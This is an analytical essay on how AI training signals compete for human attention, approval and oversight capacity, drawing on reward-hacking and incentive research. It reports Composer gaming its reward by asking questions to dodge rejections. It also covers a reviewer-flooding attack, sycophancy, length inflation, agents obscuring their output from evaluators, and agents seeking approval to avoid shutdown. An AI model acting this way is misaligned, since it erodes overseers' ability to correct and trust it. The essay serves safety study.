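# Human attention, approval and oversight capacity as resources that AI training signals compete for

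## Attention, approval and oversight capacity: what they are and why they are scarce

Developers train many AI systems on signals that come from people, such as clicks, star ratings, choices between two answers, and permissions. Some researchers in AI safety and human-computer interaction see human attention and approval as resources that very different systems compete for. They worry that this competition may weaken the careful judgement that makes human signals worth collecting.

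A coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that edits files and runs commands without step-by-step instructions. Suppose a developer asks one to repair a broken payment form. The agent first shows a plan and waits for approval. Partway through, it stops again to ask permission for a command that changes the database. At the end it returns four hundred changed lines with a summary, and someone has to read them. If the developer keeps the code and does not complain, the company behind the agent may record a success and train the next version on it. Permission, reading time and a good rating all come from the same person, perhaps within the same half hour.

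Each step exists in current products. In the manual form of the permission step, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, stops for approval before it runs commands or modifies files (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*). Since 14 August 2026, an automated check has handled most of these requests by default in new sessions on several paid plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The agent still returns to asking the user after the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. For the rating step, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Cursor, a maker of coding tools, turns its users' responses into a reward for its coding model Composer and ships a new version as often as every five hours. To compare versions, the team looked at how often the agent's edits stayed in the codebase and how often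 users sent dissatisfied replies.

### Three resources

*Human attention* means the limited time and concentration that people can give to a system's output. In *The Economics of Attention*, Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2023) define attention as the selective allocation of a "scarce, rivalrous mental resource" to some tasks at the expense of others. A resource is rivalrous if using it for one thing leaves less for others, so a minute spent reading a summary cannot also be spent reading the code. They acknowledge that attention is a bundle of separate capacities and that treating it as one resource is a simplification, but they consider it a productive one for most economic questions.

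Two of the experiments they review bear on the developer's position. In a 1957 study, listeners could not follow two passages of prose played into different ears, yet had little trouble with a single passage at double speed. The limit, at least in hearing, lay more in the number of streams than in the total amount of information. This may also apply to people who supervise several agents at once, like the engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* who opens three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when needed. In a 1970 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, participants worked on two tasks and earned nothing unless they did the primary one perfectly. They protected the primary task and gave the other their remaining capacity. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the user of an agent must pursue their own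 goal and oversee the agent at the same time. If the user's own work is the primary task, oversight may get only the capacity that work leaves over.

*Approval* is a favourable human verdict: a click, a high rating, a preference or a permission. It takes almost no time to give and people don't run out of it; a tired developer can approve faster than a fresh one. It is scarce only when a person must choose between two answers, since only one can win, or when the verdict rests on careful reading, which takes attention. Approvals therefore vary widely in how much thought goes into them. Claude Code users, for instance, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in a person's scrutiny as they answer many approval requests.

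*Oversight capacity* is the amount of AI output people can review in a given time carefully enough to catch errors. Someone who can properly check ten database changes an hour has a capacity of ten an hour, whether the agent proposes three or three hundred. Capacity depends on skill as well as time. A colleague who has the same hour free but doesn't understand payment systems has as much attention to give, but much less capacity to oversee changes to those systems.

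*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares two guards, programs that decide which of an agent's actions a person must review. One sends the reviewer five actions a day and the other sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth routine request, the reviewer is clicking by habit and may approve a dangerous action without reading it, so the second guard is not necessarily safer, though most people would say it is. In Turan's model, the reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a set number of reviews, called the capacity. Each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches that floor at the sixty-fifth review. Turan assumed these numbers and did not fit them to real reviewers.

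*Oversight saturation* occurs when output exceeds oversight capacity, so that people review it shallowly or skip it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that saturation can go unnoticed because it may set in long before any particular failure slips through. It is also hard to measure in ordinary work because, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on human oversight is either conceptual or relies on controlled studies with artificial checking tasks. This leaves little evidence of a working developer's capacity.

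### Simon on what information consumes

The idea that abundant information makes attention scarce comes from a 1971 essay by Herbert Simon, excerpted in Conversable Economist (2015). Simon compared information to his neighbours' rabbits, which made lettuce scarce as they multiplied. Information similarly "consumes the attention of its recipients," so somebody has to decide how to divide the attention available.

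Simon argued that most of the cost of information falls on the people who receive it, and he suggested that his friends include their reading time when working out the price of their newspaper. A producer who pays only for writing and sending has little reason to stop. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) recounts Simon's example of a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind whenever the world was eventful. The office replaced them with much faster line printers, but apparently no one asked whether the officials receiving the messages, including the minister, could read at the new speed.

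He also offered a test for any machine or department that processes information: it relieves the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more information than it gives out. An agent that reads ten thousand log entries and returns one sentence passes, but one that answers a one-line request with four hundred lines of code and a page of explanation may fail, although the comparison should include the hours the developer would have spent writing the code. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) extends the argument to groups of agents. A person who issues commands one at a time sets the pace, but a person who supervises many continuously running agents does not, and has to choose which of them to look at.

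Karl Deutsch, who spoke on the same panel as Simon, thought it was too simple to picture attention as a single beam. As Caulfield summarises him, attending to something means noticing it, keeping track of it, interpreting it, choosing a response, carrying it out and learning from the result. An approval records only the choice, but careful review also requires most of the other steps.

### Proxies, rewards and pressure

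Training works by increasing a numerical score, but what people want rarely comes as a number. Developers therefore train or select systems using a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. The owner of the payment form wants the form to work, the code to be readable and customer data to stay private. A test that submits the form and looks for a confirmation page is a proxy for all three. Readability and privacy are *omitted variables*, things people value that the proxy does not measure.

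In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe a proxy reward as faulty when it fails to rank outputs as the true, unobserved objective would. An incomplete proxy need not be faulty in this sense. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a single score can preserve the order a particular task requires, and that problems arise when information is missing or mistaken and an optimizer can exploit this.

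The best-known way of building a proxy out of human verdicts is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual sequence. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. They then show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. From these choices they fit a *reward model*, a second model that gives every answer a score r and predicts which one people will prefer. The standard assumption is that

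P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer one point ahead wins about 73% of the time. Finally, developers train the language model to maximize its answers' scores minus a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

Liu and colleagues give an example from a public collection of such choices. Someone asked two models who the president of South Africa was. One answered only "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, explained that political positions change and advised checking a current source. The person preferred the longer answer, but may have done so for its accuracy, caution, courtesy or length, and one comparison cannot show which of these mattered. A reward model must infer from many such choices which features earn approval, and it can infer the wrong ones.

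A reward model is one kind of *learned proxy*, a stand-in goal acquired through training. The term also covers a goal that a system itself picks up because pursuing it tended to bring reward. For example, an agent that gets more reward when users keep its edits might come to aim at avoiding objections. Behaviour alone seldom shows whether a system has such a goal or only a habit that resembles one.

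A *verifiable reward* needs no human verdict because it comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes it as a verification function used in place of the reward model. For its Composer 2.5 model, Cursor had features removed from working codebases, set the agent to rebuild them, and used the existing tests as the reward. People decided what those tests should check, but nobody has to approve the agent's answer. Other signals come directly from what people do. *Engagement* is observed use: clicks, watch time, replies and return visits.

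*Optimization pressure* is how strongly training or selection pushes a system towards high proxy scores. Choosing the best-rated of ten thousand drafts applies far more pressure than choosing the better-rated of two. In RLHF, a weaker penalty for drift also increases the pressure. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports a finding from earlier studies that the gap between proxy and true reward widens as pressure grows, whatever the optimizer's intent. Wang and colleagues explain that this happens because hard optimization leads to unusual outputs, and the evaluator's scores are least reliable for outputs of which it saw few examples.

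### Using up and steering

A system can compete for a human resource by using it up, which leaves less for everything else. The developer spends the afternoon reading the first agent's four hundred lines and their summary, then only glances at a second agent's output. The first agent doesn't have to aim for this, because long output is enough to cause it.

A system can also steer the resource towards a favourable verdict. A reviewer may approve code because its summary is confident and easy to skim, when the code alone would not have earned approval. *Sycophancy*, the habit of endorsing or flattering a user's view at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement, is one form of this. A system has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable, such as a reviewer's confidence, when influencing that variable is a way to raise its score. This incentive arises from how the score works and can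 exist even in a system that does not plan.

One way to tell the two apart is to imagine a reviewer with unlimited time. Agents' demands on the reviewer's attention would then do no harm, because there would be enough for all of them, but a misleading summary could still deceive the reviewer. Simon's father had a rule that guards against both problems: "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." Waiting until the salesman has gone gives the buyer time to think and stops the salesman from shaping the decision.

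In practice, a system can use up people's attention and steer their approval at the same time. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer at one point learned to put off risky edits by asking users clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. Each question took some of the user's attention, but it also let Composer avoid an unfavourable verdict, which is closer to steering. Editing rates would have fallen steeply if the team had not noticed the pattern in its monitoring and changed the reward. In Turan's simulated attack, an adversary deliberately combines the two by filling the queue with harmless requests so that a worn-out reviewer approves the harmful one.

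### The thesis in three claims

The argument that training signals set AI systems competing for human judgement, and degrade it in the process, breaks into three claims:

1. Approval is useful to a system under most of the signals on which developers train.
2. Those signals leave uncounted the quality of the judgement behind the approval.
3. Stronger optimization therefore wears that quality down.

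The claim about usefulness borrows from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Something is *instrumentally useful* if it helps achieve some other goal. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes Bostrom's thesis that certain means would help an agent reach its goal across a wide range of final goals. Bostrom's list of these means includes self-preservation and acquiring resources, and the present claim counts human approval as a resource. The claim can mean that agents pursue approval because they understand that it is useful, or only that training reinforces whatever outputs win approval. Evidence for the second, weaker reading does not establish the first. The word "most" in the claim also needs checking, since a verifiable reward may involve no approval.

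An approval log doesn't show how carefully someone reviewed an action, because a yes after ten minutes of reading looks the same as a yes after half a second. Mitchell and colleagues say the danger arises when the measured target, user approval, diverges from the intended one, correct action that someone has properly scrutinised. Developers may already collect data that would distinguish the two kinds of approval, such as review time or later corrections, though this may vary by product.

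The "therefore" in the last claim needs support, because training does not wear down everything a score leaves out. Something has to connect a high score with poor judgement, and a theorem on omitted variables states conditions under which such a connection exists. In the developer's case, the output could be so plentiful that reviewers tire, or so reassuring that they see no reason to look closely.

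## How optimizing an incomplete goal drains what it leaves out

Leaving something out of a score does not by itself harm it. If a school examines only mathematics, its pupils' singing will not suffer unless extra mathematics lessons replace music lessons. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model this mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* and work out when a system that pursues an incomplete proxy eventually leaves people worse off.

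### The model and the exchange argument

The model describes the world by L numbers, one for each attribute that people value. People prefer more of every attribute, and a utility function U(s) measures how good a state s is overall. Because resources are limited, a state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a constraint function that rises whenever any attribute rises. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

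The designer cannot write down U in full, so they give the system a proxy that counts only J of the L attributes and leaves out the other L − J, the omitted variables. The system then changes the state continuously, always within the constraint, until the proxy score is as high as possible. The model applies however the system does this, whether it is a ranking algorithm that improves by trial and error or an agent that plans.

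Theorem 1 shows that if the state settles at a final point, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. This holds for any proxy that is continuous and rises with each attribute it counts.

The proof rests on an exchange. Suppose the system has settled while some omitted attribute is still above its floor.

1. Lower that attribute slightly. The proxy score stays the same, because the proxy does not count the attribute, but C falls and some resources become free.
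2. Spend those resources on an attribute that the proxy does count. Because C is continuous, there is always room for some increase, however small.
3. The new state is possible and scores higher, so the system had not reached the maximum after all.

The system can make the same exchange with every omitted attribute, so none of them can stay above its floor. Each one falls only because it ties up resources that could raise the score. The proof does not use U, so Theorem 1 alone does not establish that anyone ends up worse off. If the omitted attributes matter little, draining them may be worthwhile.

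### A recommender with finite attention

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the system's goal.

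A sum of squares rises with an attribute only while that attribute is above zero, so the example fits the model if every floor is zero. Suppose the system starts from a chronological feed with high diversity and well-being, at (1, 1, 7, 7). On the simplest path, revenue and quality rise together while diversity and well-being fall together:

| Revenue, quality, diversity, well-being | Proxy score | True utility |
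|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Each further gain in revenue and quality reduces diversity and well-being by more than the last. At the start, a small gain reduces them by only a seventh as much. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the loss equals the gain, and utility is at its maximum. By (7, 7, 1, 1) the loss is seven times the gain, and utility has fallen back to its starting level. Raising the proxy score by the last 1% then lowers utility by almost two more units.

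A designer who watches only the proxy sees it rise steadily. Up to the midpoint the designer is right to be pleased, which may be why people come to trust such a proxy before it fails. This is only arithmetic, and it would take evidence from real ranking systems to show whether any of them has passed its midpoint.

Counting more attributes in the proxy would raise the final utility, but choosing a different pair would not, because every pair ends at 14.1. A proxy for revenue alone ends at 10, while one that counts any three attributes ends at 17.3, which is above the starting utility but below the best possible.

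### When the loss exceeds the gain

An incomplete proxy can therefore drain an attribute completely and still leave people better off. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the damage has no limit. For any level of utility, however low, optimization eventually pushes utility to that level or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when, for each level of utility, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and reach that level form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. This is typically true when returns diminish, so that each further unit of resources spent on a counted attribute yields less than the last.

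The recommender with zero floors avoids the unlimited loss because its utility can never fall below zero. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth generalizes this into an objection. In one of his examples, a world with two equally valued attributes starts at (2, 2), and a system optimizes only the first. The world ends at about (4.25, 0), slightly better than where it began, because the second attribute hits its floor before the trade-off does much harm. Theorem 2 applies only when the floors are low enough, and they may not be. Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a worst possible value, although proxies can clearly fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

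Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that optimizing the proxy ends below the starting point. Actual Balance seems easier to check than compactness, because one only has to judge whether people could do without the attribute entirely. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The recommender could lose all its community well-being and still reach 17.3, so it fails Neth's test, but it ends below its start because it also loses diversity.

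### Reviewers as an omitted variable

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not apply their model to the people who review AI output, so extending it to them takes some reinterpretation. The developer with the broken payment form values working code, some time left in her afternoon, and a judgement of the code that she reaches by examining it rather than by following the agent's account. Training counts her verdict, but her time and the independence of her judgement are omitted variables. The limited resource is her capacity for attention.

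In the original model, the counted attributes are things people want, but a verdict has little value in itself. Neth shows that Theorem 1 still holds despite this difference. Its proof requires the proxy to rise with the counted attribute but doesn't require true utility to do so, so the attribute can merely correlate with something valuable. Approval correlates with good work under ordinary conditions, but Neth warns that such correlations are fragile once a system optimizes for them.

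Suppose the agent's reports currently leave the developer ten spare minutes. If a longer explanation would take five of those minutes but make her slightly more likely to approve, it would score higher, so further training will favour it. Similarly, if a summary that steers her towards a conclusion wins approval more often than one that lists the agent's doubts, training will favour the steering summary. The score doesn't count the time she loses in the first case or the independence she loses in the second.

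Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review time drops while the approval rate stays constant, or fails to grow as the agent's operations become more complex. Either pattern may mean that people are thinking less critically, but a proxy that consists of approvals would not show the change.

Combining many verdicts can further hide each reviewer's judgement. *Knowing What You Know* (2026) examines a deployed system in which people confirm or correct a model's output and a majority vote settles each label. Removing one reviewer rarely changes the result, so no one can work out from the votes what any individual's judgement contributed. The only individual signal left is the number of items each person got through. An organisation that valued its reviewers by that number would reward speed.

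An experiment on answer length resembles the model, at least for the reader's time. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, with a standard form of RLHF in which longer answers could earn more reward. Its average answer on a test of chat quality grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. When the researchers instead used a method that rescales the reward to curb length, the average answer was 1,178 tokens, barely longer than before training, and Qwen3-8B's score on the test still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

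Unlike the resources in the model, attention recovers. A reviewer who has no concentration left on Monday evening can concentrate again on Tuesday, so a system that drains attention uses it up each day but not permanently. Skill and habits of checking may recover less easily, though establishing that would require measurements of how review declines under load.

### How hard the trade-off is

Theorem 1 applies only when there is a real trade-off, and work with AI does not always involve one. A short, clean fix may be both more likely to win approval and quicker to read. As long as such improvements remain, a system can raise its score without taking anything from the reviewer. In the model, a system that keeps optimizing eventually runs out of them, and only trade-offs remain.

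The length experiment does not fit this point neatly. The doubled answers took more of the reader's time, but the shorter answers achieved comparable or better gains in quality, so the extra length was mostly waste. The system traded the reader's time for a higher reward, and the reward overvalued length. This result is more hopeful than the model, since correcting the reward saved the reader's time without visibly lowering quality. It also means that a system can drain an omitted variable well before it runs out of better options.

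The drain may also be partial. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a result from economics in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Their agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality, and it behaves as if it gave some weight to the evaluation and some to what the designer wants. If the evaluation accounts for 80% of its behaviour, an aspect that the evaluation misses keeps a fifth of its proper weight, so the agent neglects that aspect but need not abandon it. Wang and Huang add that effort spent on aspects the evaluation measures can also improve aspects it misses, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. This reduces the neglect only for the aspects that benefit in this way.

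A goal that counts everything, including the reviewer's time, may still go wrong if the weights are wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every attribute people value but trade them off at different rates from people. Cross and colleagues prove that for any bad state on the frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls, some proxy of this kind leads to it. They leave open how likely training is to produce such a proxy. In the recommender example, a proxy that counts all four attributes but gives revenue and engagement quality seven times the weight of the other two ends at (7, 7, 1, 1), exactly as good as the start. Any heavier weighting of those two ends up worse than the start. If a company adds a small penalty for the reviewer's time to a large reward for approval, the outcome depends on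 the size of the penalty.

### Stopping before the limit

Both theorems describe optimization that continues until the proxy can't rise any further. Real training stops earlier, and in the recommender example people end up better off than at the start if training stops at any proxy score below 14.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) makes a related but more general point about agents that maximize a fixed score for outcomes when the score only approximates what the designer wants. The paper's baseline is the best an agent could do if it knew nothing about its environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. Under the paper's assumptions, a highly capable agent does worse than this baseline unless the score contains an impractically large amount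 of information about the designer's preferences.

They then limit the agent's capability. The limited agent chooses its behaviour P to maximize

λ × (expected proxy score) − (distance of P from the baseline behaviour),

where λ is the optimization pressure. With λ near zero the agent hardly departs from the baseline, and with a very large λ it acts almost as if it had no limit. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designer can convey, there is some proxy within that allowance and some λ above zero for which the agent beats the baseline on average. The proof requires that some of the baseline behaviours sometimes turn out better than others, so that even a crude score has something to select. They call the result Goldilocks' Law.

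The penalty for drift in RLHF has the same form, and ending training early has a similar effect. The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, but it does not cover every flawed proxy or specify which λ to use. Marklund and colleagues also note that limiting an agent limits the good it can do.

Neth considers a simple rule, which is to optimize until things start to get worse and then stop. This avoids measuring every attribute, but someone still has to notice when things get worse. He points out that harm may arrive late and that other events may be making things better or worse at the same time. For example, a developer whose team ships and approves more code each month may learn only after an outage that nobody had been reading it.

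### Limiting impact and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to forbid the system to change any omitted attribute. Every gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility, provided the proxy values the counted attributes correctly. But this rule can leave the system unable to improve anything. In the recommender example, holding diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units, and revenue and quality are already as high as the other two units allow. The remedy also requires a way to protect attributes that nobody has listed. It is easier to picture for reviewers, since a company could require an agent to earn its approvals without taking more reading time than before.

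The second remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals a person looks at the state and decides whether to leave the proxy alone, replace it or switch the system off. If the system could destroy any amount of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in score, the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that everything the system takes from one attribute goes into another that the proxy counts.

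The person should then count the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the gain in utility from a little more of an attribute divided by what that increase uses up. At (1, 1, 7, 7), the sensitivities of revenue and engagement quality are 1/2 and those of diversity and well-being are 1/14, so the designers were right to begin with revenue and quality. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four are equal, and the person should stop. If the steps are small enough, utility is guaranteed to rise. If the person also applies the first remedy, counting only the most and least sensitive attributes at each step and holding the others fixed, the procedure reaches the best possible state.

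The guarantee holds only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react. They have to observe the state, including the parts that the proxy does not count, judge which attributes now matter most, and act before the old proxy stops being a good guide. Neth doubts that this is realistic, because people use proxies precisely when they cannot measure all of these things.

Even when people can make the judgement, doing so uses attention that other work also needs. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that put questions to one person, and treats that person's attention as a scarce resource that every question uses up. The model assumes that each answer is correct. That assumption is doubtful when reviewers are tired, and a hurried update based on their mistakes can make the proxy worse. *Knowing What You Know* describes the reviewer who is fast, decisive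 and wrong as the most dangerous one, because a system retrained on that person's confident corrections inherits the error.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that their second remedy works only if the system does not hinder people's ability to adjust the proxy. In the extension to reviewers, that ability depends largely on time and independent judgement, which a score based on approval omits. A system pursuing that score could therefore weaken the remedy.

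Wang and Huang suspect that this gets worse as agents improve. More capable agents produce longer and more intricate work, so an evaluation of fixed size covers a smaller share of it, even if no agent intends this. They also conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent benefits from putting effort into making its output harder to assess, and that further improvement could then leave people worse off for a time. They have only a partial proof, and it depends on assumptions about how much effort an agent needs to degrade its own evaluation.

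## When a training signal makes human approval worth influencing

A system trained on a score that doesn't include a reviewer's time can use up that time, even if she plays no part in the scoring. Influencing her judgement is useful in fewer cases, because the system's output must be able to change her judgement and that change must be able to raise the score. Whether these conditions hold depends on where people are involved between the output and the score, which varies between training signals. The claim that approval is useful under most or nearly all signals therefore has to be checked for each one.

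### Tracing a path through a person

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) traces such chains with *causal influence diagrams*, which are made of points joined by arrows. One point is the decision the system makes, another is its score, and the rest are facts about the world. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another, and an arrow into the decision means that the system has that information when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

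A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable X exactly when its arrows form a path from the decision to X and another from X to the score. Without the first path, the system can't change X, and without the second, it gains nothing by doing so. Everitt and colleagues prove that when both paths exist, some choice of numbers produces the incentive, though other choices may not.

The main example is a system that chooses posts to maximize clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what she clicks, so the system can have an incentive to control her opinions. Her original opinions also affect her clicks, but the system has no incentive to control them because no post can change what she thought before she saw it.

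This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the definition. Suppose a calm user clicks on 50% of political posts and 60% of apolitical ones. Political posts make her angry, and when angry she clicks on 80% of them. A system that maximizes clicks will show her political posts. If she saw the same political posts but kept the opinions that apolitical posts would have left her with, she would click on only 50%. The other 30 percentage points come from the change in her opinions, so the system has an incentive to control her opinions.

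If the user would have clicked on 80% of political posts even when calm, the system would still have shown them and she would still have become angry, but the system would have had no incentive to anger her. Everitt and colleagues deliberately leave out such side effects. The same distinction applies when a developer reviews four hundred lines of an agent's code. If her tiredness doesn't affect the score, the agent has no incentive to tire her, even though the review still does. If tired reviewers approve more often and approval earns reward, her tiredness is on the causal path from the agent's actions to its reward, so the agent may have an incentive to tire her. The test can therefore detect possible steering, but not resources that a system uses up by accident.

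A person can also influence the system. Everitt and colleagues say that a system has a *response incentive* on a variable when every optimal policy responds to it, and they note that this may be desirable for a shutdown button. Ideally, oversight would give the agent an incentive to respond to a reviewer's objections without giving it any incentive to prevent her from objecting.

### Predicted clicks and the problem of retraining

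To remove the incentive to change opinions, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences, instead of for real clicks. In the example above, the model would predict 50% for political posts and 60% for apolitical ones, so the recommender would show apolitical posts. These posts can still change the user's opinions, but those changes no longer affect the recommender's score. The recommender still has an incentive to show content the user is likely to want, because that content has high predicted clicks. The platform gets fewer real clicks, 60% instead of 80%.

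This works only if the predictions describe the user as she was before the recommender influenced her. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the platform offered it on its own. That may be hard, because most of a platform's click records come from people who have already read many recommended posts.

The diagram can also be wrong. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers often assume which part of a system is the agent, and that a wrong assumption can undermine the safety analysis. The paper defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects.

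In one example, a mouse on an icy floor chooses between left and right. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If the mouse learned that someone now usually put the cheese on the left, it would switch, so it counts as an agent. A thermostat does not count as an agent, because it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count.

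The same reasoning applies to AI systems trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, but not the finished policy, because it generally no longer adapts once training ends. In the recommender diagram, the incentive to change opinions therefore belongs to the process that trains the program and keeps retraining it, although it is easy to misread the diagram as giving that incentive to the deployed program.

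This also matters for the predicted-clicks remedy. Suppose political posts stopped making people angry. A recommender trained on real clicks would learn to show different posts, while one trained against a fixed model of the user would keep showing the same ones. But companies update their user models. If the next model learns from users whose opinions were changed by earlier recommendations, its predictions will reflect how posts affect opinions, and those predictions will shape the next recommender. No single round of training rewards influence that helps in a later round, but a team that compares several rounds and keeps the most successful recommender could unintentionally reward it.

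### Six signals compared

The table applies the test to six common signals. For each, it covers a person's influence on the score during training and identifies which human variable lies on the path.

| Signal | Path from output to score | Does it pass through a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Item → user's attention and opinions → click → reward | Yes, directly |
| User ratings | Answer → user's impression → rating → reward | Yes, directly |
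| Paid raters | Answer → rater's impression → choice → reward model → reward for later answers | Yes, usually indirectly |
| Frozen reward model | Answer → model's score → reward | No |
| Verifiable reward | Answer → automatic check → reward | No, unless the task involves a person |
| Choice of model to release | Behaviour → testers' and users' impressions → release | Yes, indirectly, between versions |

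Clicks are the clearest case, and the only one of the six in which human attention is a large part of what the system competes for, because nobody clicks on an item without noticing it. A rating also requires someone to look, but a quick look may be enough, and a longer one may lower the rating if the answer has a hidden fault. Training on ratings therefore rewards a system for influencing the user's impression of the answer, but not necessarily for holding her attention. Cursor's Composer influenced verdicts differently, by asking questions to put off edits that users might have rejected.

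Unlike users, paid raters have little stake in the answer. They may see a conversation once, choose between two replies and move on. A misleading explanation can win that comparison, but a lasting change in the rater's beliefs would bring no further reward. In the usual form of RLHF, raters' choices affect the rewards only for later answers, through the reward model. If a company used each choice directly as a reward for the answer that produced it, the link between approval and reward would be as direct as it is for user ratings.

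A frozen reward model is one that developers have trained on human verdicts and no longer update. It scores the language model's new answers before anyone reads them, so influencing a reader cannot raise the score. This resembles the predicted-clicks remedy, which also replaces a live response with a prediction, and it has a similar weakness. If confident explanations misled the raters, the reward model will have learned to favour confident explanations, and training against it will produce more of them. Users may then receive persuasive but mistaken answers even though training gave the language model no incentive to influence anyone. If the developers later ask raters to compare the new answers and update the reward model, influencing raters can again raise scores indirectly.

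A verifiable reward removes people from the scoring more completely. When Cursor's agent rebuilds a missing feature and the existing tests pass, no one's impression of the code affects the score. But an agent may need a person to supply a password, explain a requirement or permit a command before it can pass the tests. Its score then depends on the person's cooperation, even though the person does not set the score. If a program plays the user during training, the agent needs the program's cooperation instead, though the agent's habits might carry over to real people.

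Many systems also train on more than one signal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. If the reward model is frozen, no person takes part in computing the agent's reward, although one part of that reward imitates human approval.

The last signal is the choice among finished models. A company tries several versions, asks testers and users what they think, and releases one. For example, users' approval in early trials helped an unusually flattering update of OpenAI's GPT-4o reach the public in 2025. Release decisions can favour models that people like even if the models learn nothing from those decisions. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes the process as evolution. The unit of selection is a lineage, which can be the running copies of one model or the successive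 versions of an agent. In each generation, people keep the copies whose action they reward and discard the rest. If every copy takes the same action and people do not reward it, the lineage ends, however many copies there were.

An AI system might also come to want deployment for its own sake, regardless of the reward it gets. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* lists this as an alternative to seeking a high reward. Such a system would care about the approval of the people who decide whether to deploy it, even if every reward in its training had come from automatic tests.

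"Nearly every" is therefore too strong. "Most" is accurate for the kinds of signal, because four of the six pass through a live person, but it may not be accurate for how much training depends on approval. Developers train coding models extensively in environments with tests, where the path is usually absent, while a company might make only a few release decisions a year. The diagrams cannot be used to determine which matters more. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams do not measure the relative strength of incentives and are poorly suited to representing causal relationships that change over time.

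### Approval as a way to keep options open

Human approval might be useful to an agent even when no person affects its score, because people who disapprove of a system can retrain it or switch it off. An agent that aims to pass as many tests as possible cannot pass any more once its developer stops it, so keeping the developer satisfied could serve that aim, as it could many others. This assumes that the agent has a goal extending beyond the present task and understands its situation well enough to connect approval with being left to run.

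Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave this idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They model the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another and a reward for each state. They define a state's power by how well an agent can do from there on average across many possible reward functions. Their theorem applies when the futures open after action A include a relabelled copy of all the futures open after action B. In that case, for any reward function, at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states make A optimal as make B optimal.

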